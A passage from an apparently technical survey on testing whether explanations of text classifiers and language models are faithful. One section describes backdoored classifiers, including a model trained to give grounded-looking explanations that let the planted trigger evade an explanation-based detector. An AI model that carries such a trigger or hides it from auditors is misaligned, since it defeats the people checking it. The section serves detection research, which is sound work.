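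The objection applies most strongly to treating a pass as proof that an explanation is faithful. A failure still has some value because, whatever happened inside the network, the inserted word changed the class and the explanation didn't mention it. How serious that omission is depends on what the reader wanted from the explanation.

One use of an explanation is to predict what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests this by having other models read an explanation and predict the first model's answer to a changed input. It reports that explanations help them predict it correctly. It calls an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predicting models get the answer wrong after reading it. An explanation that fails the insertion test because it omits one odd word could still help predict the model's answers to most inputs.

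### Asking a model for its own flip

A model can also explain a decision by naming an edit to the input that would have changed the decision. A researcher can test this counterfactual explanation by making the edit and running the model again in a new conversation.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on three small tabular datasets that they turned into sentences. The income dataset, for example, had 1,920 combinations of age and education, and the models predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000. By running every combination, the researchers found each model's decision boundary and the smallest edit that would flip each prediction.

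When the models were not told to keep their edits small, an average of 97% of their edits on the income data flipped the prediction, but many were far larger than necessary. On the house price data, when OpenAI's o3 had to change a cheaper house into one it would price above $1.5 million, it set the floor area and the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to the highest values allowed in 46% of cases. Such an edit flips the prediction but gives a user almost no information about where the boundary lies.

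When the models were asked for the smallest possible edit, their average success on the income data fell to 36%, and they now tended to change too little. Averaged over all three datasets, they found the smallest edit that flipped the prediction in only 15% of cases, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of its failed edits failed under every wording, so an unstable boundary does not explain the failures. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better, although more capable models had no clear advantage in this study.

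Results on ordinary text look much better. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten open models to make minimal edits to film reviews and to sentence pairs from e-SNLI. The largest Llama and Qwen models flipped their own predictions in 82% to 96% of cases, depending on the task and prompt. The smallest Llama model did so in only 3% to 6% of film reviews.

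The task probably explains much of the contrast with the tabular study. A model can reverse a review's sentiment by changing "dull" to "engaging", which may take the review far past the decision boundary even if most of the text stays the same. Nobody knows the smallest edit that would flip the prediction for such a review, so the experiment could not measure how far the model's edits exceeded it. A high flip rate also doesn't require self-knowledge. Anyone could guess that removing "charming" would change the toy classifier's prediction to negative, but only someone who knew its weights would suggest changing "movie" to "film". Having a different model write the edits would show how much of the success comes from general knowledge about sentiment.

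Kalyvas and colleagues also had the models list the important words before editing. They compared this prompt with a plain request for an edit and with a request made in the same conversation as the original classification. In 15 of 20 settings, listing the words first produced the edits that overlapped most with evidence people had marked. The researchers conclude that this prompt made the edits less faithful, but their figures are mixed. The flip rate was higher than with the plain request in 11 of the 20 settings, but lower than with the same-conversation request in 13.

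### Using counterfactuals to find important words

In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o first write a counterfactual for a review, then use it to name the words that had mattered most in the original. They scored the list by masking the named words, having the same model fill the gaps to reverse the sentiment, and checking whether its classification flipped.

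The gains over asking for the important words were small and uneven. When Llama named two words per film-review sentence, the flip rate rose from 82% to 90%. When GPT-4o named three words per long review, it rose from 44% to 46%. In one variant, the model used the counterfactual to revise an earlier list. This lowered Llama's flip rate on short product reviews from 82% to 74% when it named one word. Each dataset contributed only 100 reviews, so the largest of these differences is eight reviews.

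The words the model writes into the gaps may cause a flip, as the replacement words may in LIME-LLM. If an explanation named only "movie" in "slow but charming movie", the model could write "slow but charming failure" and probably flip its own prediction, even if "movie" had not been decisive. The study doesn't compare the named words with randomly chosen ones, which would show how often the filling alone is enough to flip the prediction.

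### Explanations from classifiers with planted triggers

An attacker who tampers with a classifier's training can plant a trigger, a hidden pattern that makes the classifier assign any text containing it to a class the attacker chose. The classifier behaves normally on other texts, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the trigger. The insertion test requires knowing which words to insert and look for, so an auditor cannot use it directly.

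Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, instead check whether the explanation is grounded in the text. They score it on how many of its content words also occur in the input and how closely it resembles any one clause. They set the threshold for suspicion using 256 clean examples, aiming to flag no more than about 5% of clean texts.

The experiments covered two language models with about seven billion parameters each, five datasets and four kinds of trigger, for a total of 40 combinations. When the trigger determined the class, the explanation often had little connection to the text. The usual measure of detection is the chance that a triggered text looks more suspicious than a clean one, and it was at least 0.94 in 39 combinations and 0.75 in the other. At the chosen threshold, at most 10% of the attacks escaped detection in those 39 combinations, and about half did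 in the other.

The tampering in these attacks had targeted only the class. Liu and Zou then trained one model on news items to give plausible, grounded-looking explanations as well. Detection fell to between 0.37 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5. Even with a threshold that flagged 10% of clean texts, between 69% and 92% of attacks escaped. An explanation that copied the input would defeat this score, as it does the insertion test, because all its words would occur in the text.

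As a second check, they asked the model to quote its evidence, then ran it on the quotations alone and on the text without them, similar to tests of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. They also ran it on separate parts of the text to see whether each supported the same class. This raised detection to between 0.63 and 0.67 and reduced the share of attacks that escaped to between 46% and 63%. The check still relies on the compromised model to judge its own evidence, and a quotation may contain the trigger. Liu and Zou therefore describe explanations as "useful traces, not certificates" and recommend using the results to decide which texts people should review.

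## Checking the tests on classifiers whose reasons are known

An attacker who plants a trigger in a classifier knows why it predicts a particular class whenever the trigger appears. Researchers can likewise build a classifier whose reason they know, then check which explainers identify that reason. They can also check whether a faithfulness test scores an explanation higher if it includes that reason. The toy classifiers have served this purpose so far, but a neural network is much less orderly.

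### Planted cues

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted cues in three real datasets: short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments. They invented tokens that never occur in the original texts, inserted them at random places in copies of examples, and relabelled each copy to match the cue. The copies made the datasets 20% larger.

In the simplest cue, the token "#0" marks class 0 and "#1" marks class 1. In another version, these tokens mark the class only if another special token is present. In an ordered pair, both tokens appear and the first one determines the class.

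Two checks showed that the networks used the cues. On new texts that all contained a cue, these networks were at least 99.7% accurate. Networks trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts indicated the label. Training with the cues lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the three cues.

Bastings and colleagues then counted how many of an explainer's top-ranked words belonged to the cue. They looked at the top word for the simplest cue and the top two for the others. These are the shares for short film reviews, using the length of the gradient for the plain gradient and a mask or unknown-word symbol as the baseline for integrated gradients:

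| Explainer | BERT: single token | Token in context | Ordered pair | BiLSTM: single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

No explainer was best for both networks. For BERT, the plain gradient scored at least 0.87 on all nine combinations of dataset and cue. But averaging the numbers in each word's gradient, instead of taking the gradient's length, lowered the scores to between 0.34 and 0.46. A result for "the gradient" therefore means little unless the researchers say how they turned each word's gradient into a single number.

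The BERT results raise doubts about adversarial sensitivity. On short film reviews, Manna and Sett's test ranked the unsigned plain gradient last of six explainers and integrated gradients first. But when the reason for the classifier's prediction was known, the plain gradient found it almost every time and integrated gradients often missed it.

This does not directly refute Manna and Sett's result, because their classifiers had no planted cues, and invented tokens may be easier to detect with a gradient than ordinary words. The experiment also establishes only which words mattered, not the direction of their effect, so it does not penalize an explainer that reports no signs.

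### A classifier with nothing to explain

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, did the reverse and removed every possible reason. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas, and gave them random labels. BERT and the newer ModernBERT, trained on this data, scored about as well as guessing. An unbiased explainer should then rank each position first about equally often.

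To measure position bias, they recorded where the top-ranked token fell in 1,000 test sequences, for ten training runs of each network. They then measured how far these positions were from an even spread, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. For BERT, the plain gradient had the largest position bias of the six explainers on all three artificial datasets, with distances of 0.39, 0.53 and 0.44. For ModernBERT, the plain gradient's distance reached 0.66 on the strings of full stops and commas, where it strongly favoured the start of the sequence.

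Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did not detect this. On the dataset where each sequence contained the same punctuation marks in a different order, both scores were 0.00 for the plain gradient. They stayed between −0.07 and 0.01 across all six explainers and both networks. Kamp and colleagues conclude that these tests cannot reveal biased explanations when the classifier has not learned its task.

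The zeros are arguably correct. If no token affects the prediction much, deleting any of them should change little, so the tests cannot distinguish a biased explainer from an unbiased one. But a reader who takes a sufficiency score near zero as a sign of a faithful explanation will still be misled.

We also can't easily tell how much of the bias comes from the explainer. A network trained on random labels may still respond slightly more to its first token, in which case a gradient that favors that token could be correct. Kamp and colleagues partly address this by comparing explainers on the same network. They found that the explainers that differed most from the others were usually also the most biased, and took this as a tentative sign that an unusual explainer is less reliable. But explainers can also differ because they measure different things.

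Biases were mostly smaller on a real task, recognising texts that describe causes and effects, where both networks scored above 0.98 out of 1. Each text joined three sentences, and the dataset included all six orders of every trio, so the strongest clue should have come equally often from each position. For ModernBERT on causal texts, the distance from an even spread was 0.01 for LIME and 0.11 for SHAP. Three positions leave less room for bias than twenty, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, the plain gradient's success with planted cues and its bias on random data suggest that an explainer that is good at finding a strong reason can still produce a confident-looking answer when there isn't one.

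### Scoring tests against random explanations

Planted cues test explainers. To test the tests, Chan and colleagues defined a measure they call diagnosticity. For a faithfulness test F and two explanations *u* and *v* of the same prediction,

D(F) = P(F prefers u to v, given that u is more faithful than v).

A perfect test scores 1. It is hard to find pairs of explanations for which someone already knows which is more faithful, since the test is supposed to determine this.

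Chan and colleagues got around this by pairing an explainer's scores with random numbers. Random numbers don't depend on the classifier, so the explainer's scores are very likely to be more faithful. They prove that if this probability is above 1 − ε for every pair, the estimate is off by less than ε. They drew the explainer at random from LIME, leave-one-out, and two versions each of the plain gradient and integrated gradients, and used BERT and a convolutional network as classifiers on three datasets.

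The poor results for their two deletion-flip tests may be due partly to ties. On the toy sentence, both tests depend only on where a ranking puts "charming". One random ranking in four puts it first and ties with the correct ranking. Ties don't count as rating the correct ranking higher, so each test would have a diagnosticity of 0.75. AOPC, the average fall in probability as words are removed in order, would have a diagnosticity of 23/24, or 0.96, because it scores the correct ranking above all 23 others, though some of the differences are less than 0.0001. A test can therefore have low diagnosticity because it gives different rankings the same score, even if it never scores the worse explanation higher.

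The results with planted cues also cast some doubt on the assumption that explainers beat random numbers. When integrated gradients used padding as the baseline and explained BERT's probabilities, only 10% of the top-ranked words belonged to the ordered pair. Picking words at random would do about as well, since those sentences average about 22 tokens, including the cue.

Researchers can avoid the assumption by controlling the reason for a prediction. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends diagnosticity to free-text explanations by using edited models. If a model answers "No" to "Is Rihanna a researcher?" because she is a singer, a faithful explanation should reflect that. The same approach would work for word scores if researchers paired an explanation that names a planted cue with one that names another word.

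No one seems to have checked adversarial flip tests this way. The flip tests that Chan and colleagues scored only delete words. Yin and colleagues came close with an experiment that swapped words, but they paired each test with a different explainer. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) repeats Ju and colleagues' warning that it is risky to assume a faithful explainer will give inconsistent explanations for adversarial inputs. A year later, Manna and Sett published a test based on that assumption.

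A check on the toy pair might compare the true attribution with a random explainer that ranks the words afresh for the "movie" and "film" versions. Adversarial sensitivity rates the random explainer higher 23 times out of 24 if word scores always refer to "positive", but rates the true attribution higher 23 times out of 24 if they refer to whichever class the classifier predicts.

Bastings and colleagues' ordered pair would make a good test on a real network. Swapping "#0" and "#1" reverses the class, but these two tokens are the reason for the class both before and after the swap. A correct explanation should therefore keep both at the top, while adversarial sensitivity gives higher scores to explanations whose rankings change. A correct explanation could still score above zero, but only through changes in how it ranks words that don't decide the class.

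### Following a flip into the model

We can also learn what a flip reveals by looking for its cause inside the network. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) did this in *PSF-Med* with MedGemma 4B, a vision-language model that answered yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. With only two possible answers, the model behaves much like a text classifier, though it isn't one in the usual sense. Its margin, the raw score for "yes" minus the raw score for "no", works like the toy classifier's sum.

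They collected 158 flips in which both answers were clear and a medical language model rated the two questions more than 0.95 similar. That rating is weaker evidence of equal meaning than the question-by-question audit in their study of predictive entropy. They then used a sparse autoencoder to break down the activity at layer 17 of the model's 34 into features, and compared the features active for each question. Feature 3818 was repeatedly among those that changed most.

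The next step, called patching, tests whether that change matters. The researchers run the model on the paraphrase, undo the change in this one feature, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation:

h′ = h(paraphrase) − [f(paraphrase) − f(original)] · w,

where *h* is the activity at the layer, *f* is the strength of the feature, and *w* is the direction in which the feature pushes that activity. The words stay the same, as does everything else at that layer. If the answer moves back towards the original one, the feature carried part of the effect of the rewording.

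Sadanandan and Behzadan's *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), a companion paper, works through one case. The question "Is there pleural effusion?" had a margin of 8.75, a firm "yes". The paraphrase "Is pleural fluid present?" had a margin of −0.625, a weak "no", and feature 3818 rose from 0 to 268. Undoing that rise moved the margin to 2.0, which restored the "yes" and recovered 2.625 of the lost 9.375, or 28%.

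*PSF-Med* reports that patching recovered an average of 45% of the margin across all 158 flips. Patching completely reversed 23 flips but recovered less than a quarter of the margin in 43 others. So the feature contributes to many of these flips but is seldom the whole cause.

As a control, the researchers patched 158 pairs whose answers agreed, and the margin moved by an average of only 0.03, compared with 1.31 for the flips. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the patch removes only the amount by which the feature changed, and there would often have been nothing to remove. In the companion paper, the feature did not change at all in 27 of 30 such pairs.

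Setting the feature to zero on every question is a better control. This lowered the share of questions whose prediction flipped from 15.6% to 10.8% and reduced accuracy by 1.3 points. Zeroing a different feature with a similar average strength left the share at 15.4%.

A flip shows that the wording changed the answer. Patching adds to this by locating a part of the network that carries the effect and measuring how much of the effect passes through it. It doesn't explain what the feature represents, and the two papers disagree about that. *PSF-Med* describes the feature as a response to formal language and reports values of 0 to 50 for questions of the form "Does this show X?" The companion paper reports a value of 296 for "Does this show pneumothorax?" and says that the feature separates questions about the presence of a finding from questions about ruling it out. Neither account fits the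 pleural example well, because both of its questions ask about presence and neither is casual.

The feature may also pass on a difference that arises earlier. When Sadanandan and Behzadan gave the model a small amount of extra training to answer paraphrases consistently, adjusting layers 0 to 10 reduced the average difference in margin by 86%, compared with 80% for layers 15 to 19, around the feature.

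*PSF-Med* also shows why a lack of flips is weak evidence about a model's reasons. On questions about whether a finding was present, MedGemma 27B flipped on 9.4% and the 4B model on 18.2%. But when a blank image replaced the X-ray, the 27B model gave the same answer to 85% of questions, compared with 66% for the 4B model. The 27B model may be more consistent partly because it relies less on the image.

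### Three tests with three different winners

Even for a model whose every output is known, established tests can disagree about which explanation is best. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with an invented model that has four on/off features. Its score is 20 with all four present, and removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations using sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity, which measures how badly an attribution predicts changes in the score:

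| Scores given to the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on exactly one test, and any two tests rank at least one pair of explanations in opposite orders. The first explanation correctly reports the effect of removing each feature alone. But the third and fourth features can largely substitute for each other, so removing both lowers the score by 19. Comprehensiveness removes the two highest-ranked features together, so it gives the best score to the explanation that ranks the third and fourth features highest.

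Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices in designing a test: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Comprehensiveness uses one altered input, the text without the words the explanation names, and counts a large fall in the model's score as good. Infidelity uses many altered inputs, counts it as good when the explanation accurately predicts the change in score, and averages the squared errors.

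They argue that no set of choices is right for every purpose, and illustrate this with loans. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley-based method splits the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason on the notice. If the credit-use figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

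The notice divides responsibility for the score reasonably well but is poor advice about what to change. Most word scores likewise divide responsibility for a prediction reasonably well but are a poor guide to which changes would flip it.

### Predicting the change before running the model

Infidelity suggests a different use for an adversarial paraphrase. Instead of asking whether the explanation changes after a flip, a researcher could ask whether the original explanation predicted the effect of the rewording. Yeh and colleagues, who proposed the measure, define it as

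infidelity = average of (φ · (x − x′) − [s(x) − s(x′)])²,

where φ is the list of importance scores, *x′* is an altered input and *s* is the model's score. The first term is the fall in the score that the explanation predicts, and the second is the fall that occurs.

For "slow but charming movie", the explainer has to predict how much the sum will change before anyone runs the classifier on the "film" version. An ordinary attribution can't do this, because it gives "movie" a score of −1 but has no score for "film". Treating the swap as a deletion would predict a rise of 1, when the sum actually falls by 2. The explanation also needs a score for the replacement word. With −1 for "movie" and −3 for "film", it correctly predicts a fall of 2. The explained class stays fixed, so both sums measure support for "positive" and the sign convention that affects adversarial sensitivity makes no difference.

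For a neural network, multiplying the gradient by the difference between the embeddings of "movie" and "film" gives such a prediction. This estimate of the change in the score is exact only if the network is linear between the two embeddings.

One correct prediction proves little. Suppose a bad explainer describes the first toy classifier using the weights of the second, which are +1 for "movie", −1 for "film" and zero for everything else. These are the falls in the first classifier's sum:

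| Change to the text | Fall predicted by the true weights | Fall predicted by the bad explainer | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "movie" becomes "film" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Delete "charming" | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Delete "slow" | −9 | 0 | −9 |

Both explanations have an infidelity of 0 on the change that flips the prediction. Averaged over all three changes, infidelity is still 0 for the true weights but about 67 for the bad explainer. An adversarial search stops at the first change that flips the prediction, so a test that used only its results could give the bad explainer a perfect score.

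Shanklin and colleagues address this kind of selection by requiring that a test make no additional use of the model's scores to decide which altered inputs to include. They don't discuss adversarial attacks, but an attack uses the scores in this way. Paraphrases written in advance would meet this requirement if the test used all of them, including those that leave the prediction unchanged.

Some flips may still be allowed, because the condition exempts reference information that is declared in advance and doesn't depend on the explanation. In the loan example, Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing a rejected applicant with an approved one close to the decision boundary, and finding such a reference can require queries to the model. A collection of flips gathered once and used for every explainer might also qualify, though it would measure only how well explainers predict changes near the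 boundary.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), from the company Guide Labs, includes advance prediction in its definition of faithfulness. The predicted and observed effects of a change to the input must agree within a stated tolerance, and the change must be of a kind that the model has met in training. Masking is a fair test of the paper's model because that model learns to handle masked tokens in training. By the same reasoning, replacing "movie" with "film" is a fair test of a film-review classifier, because both words are common in reviews. Many of TextFooler's odder substitutions would be harder to defend as fair tests.
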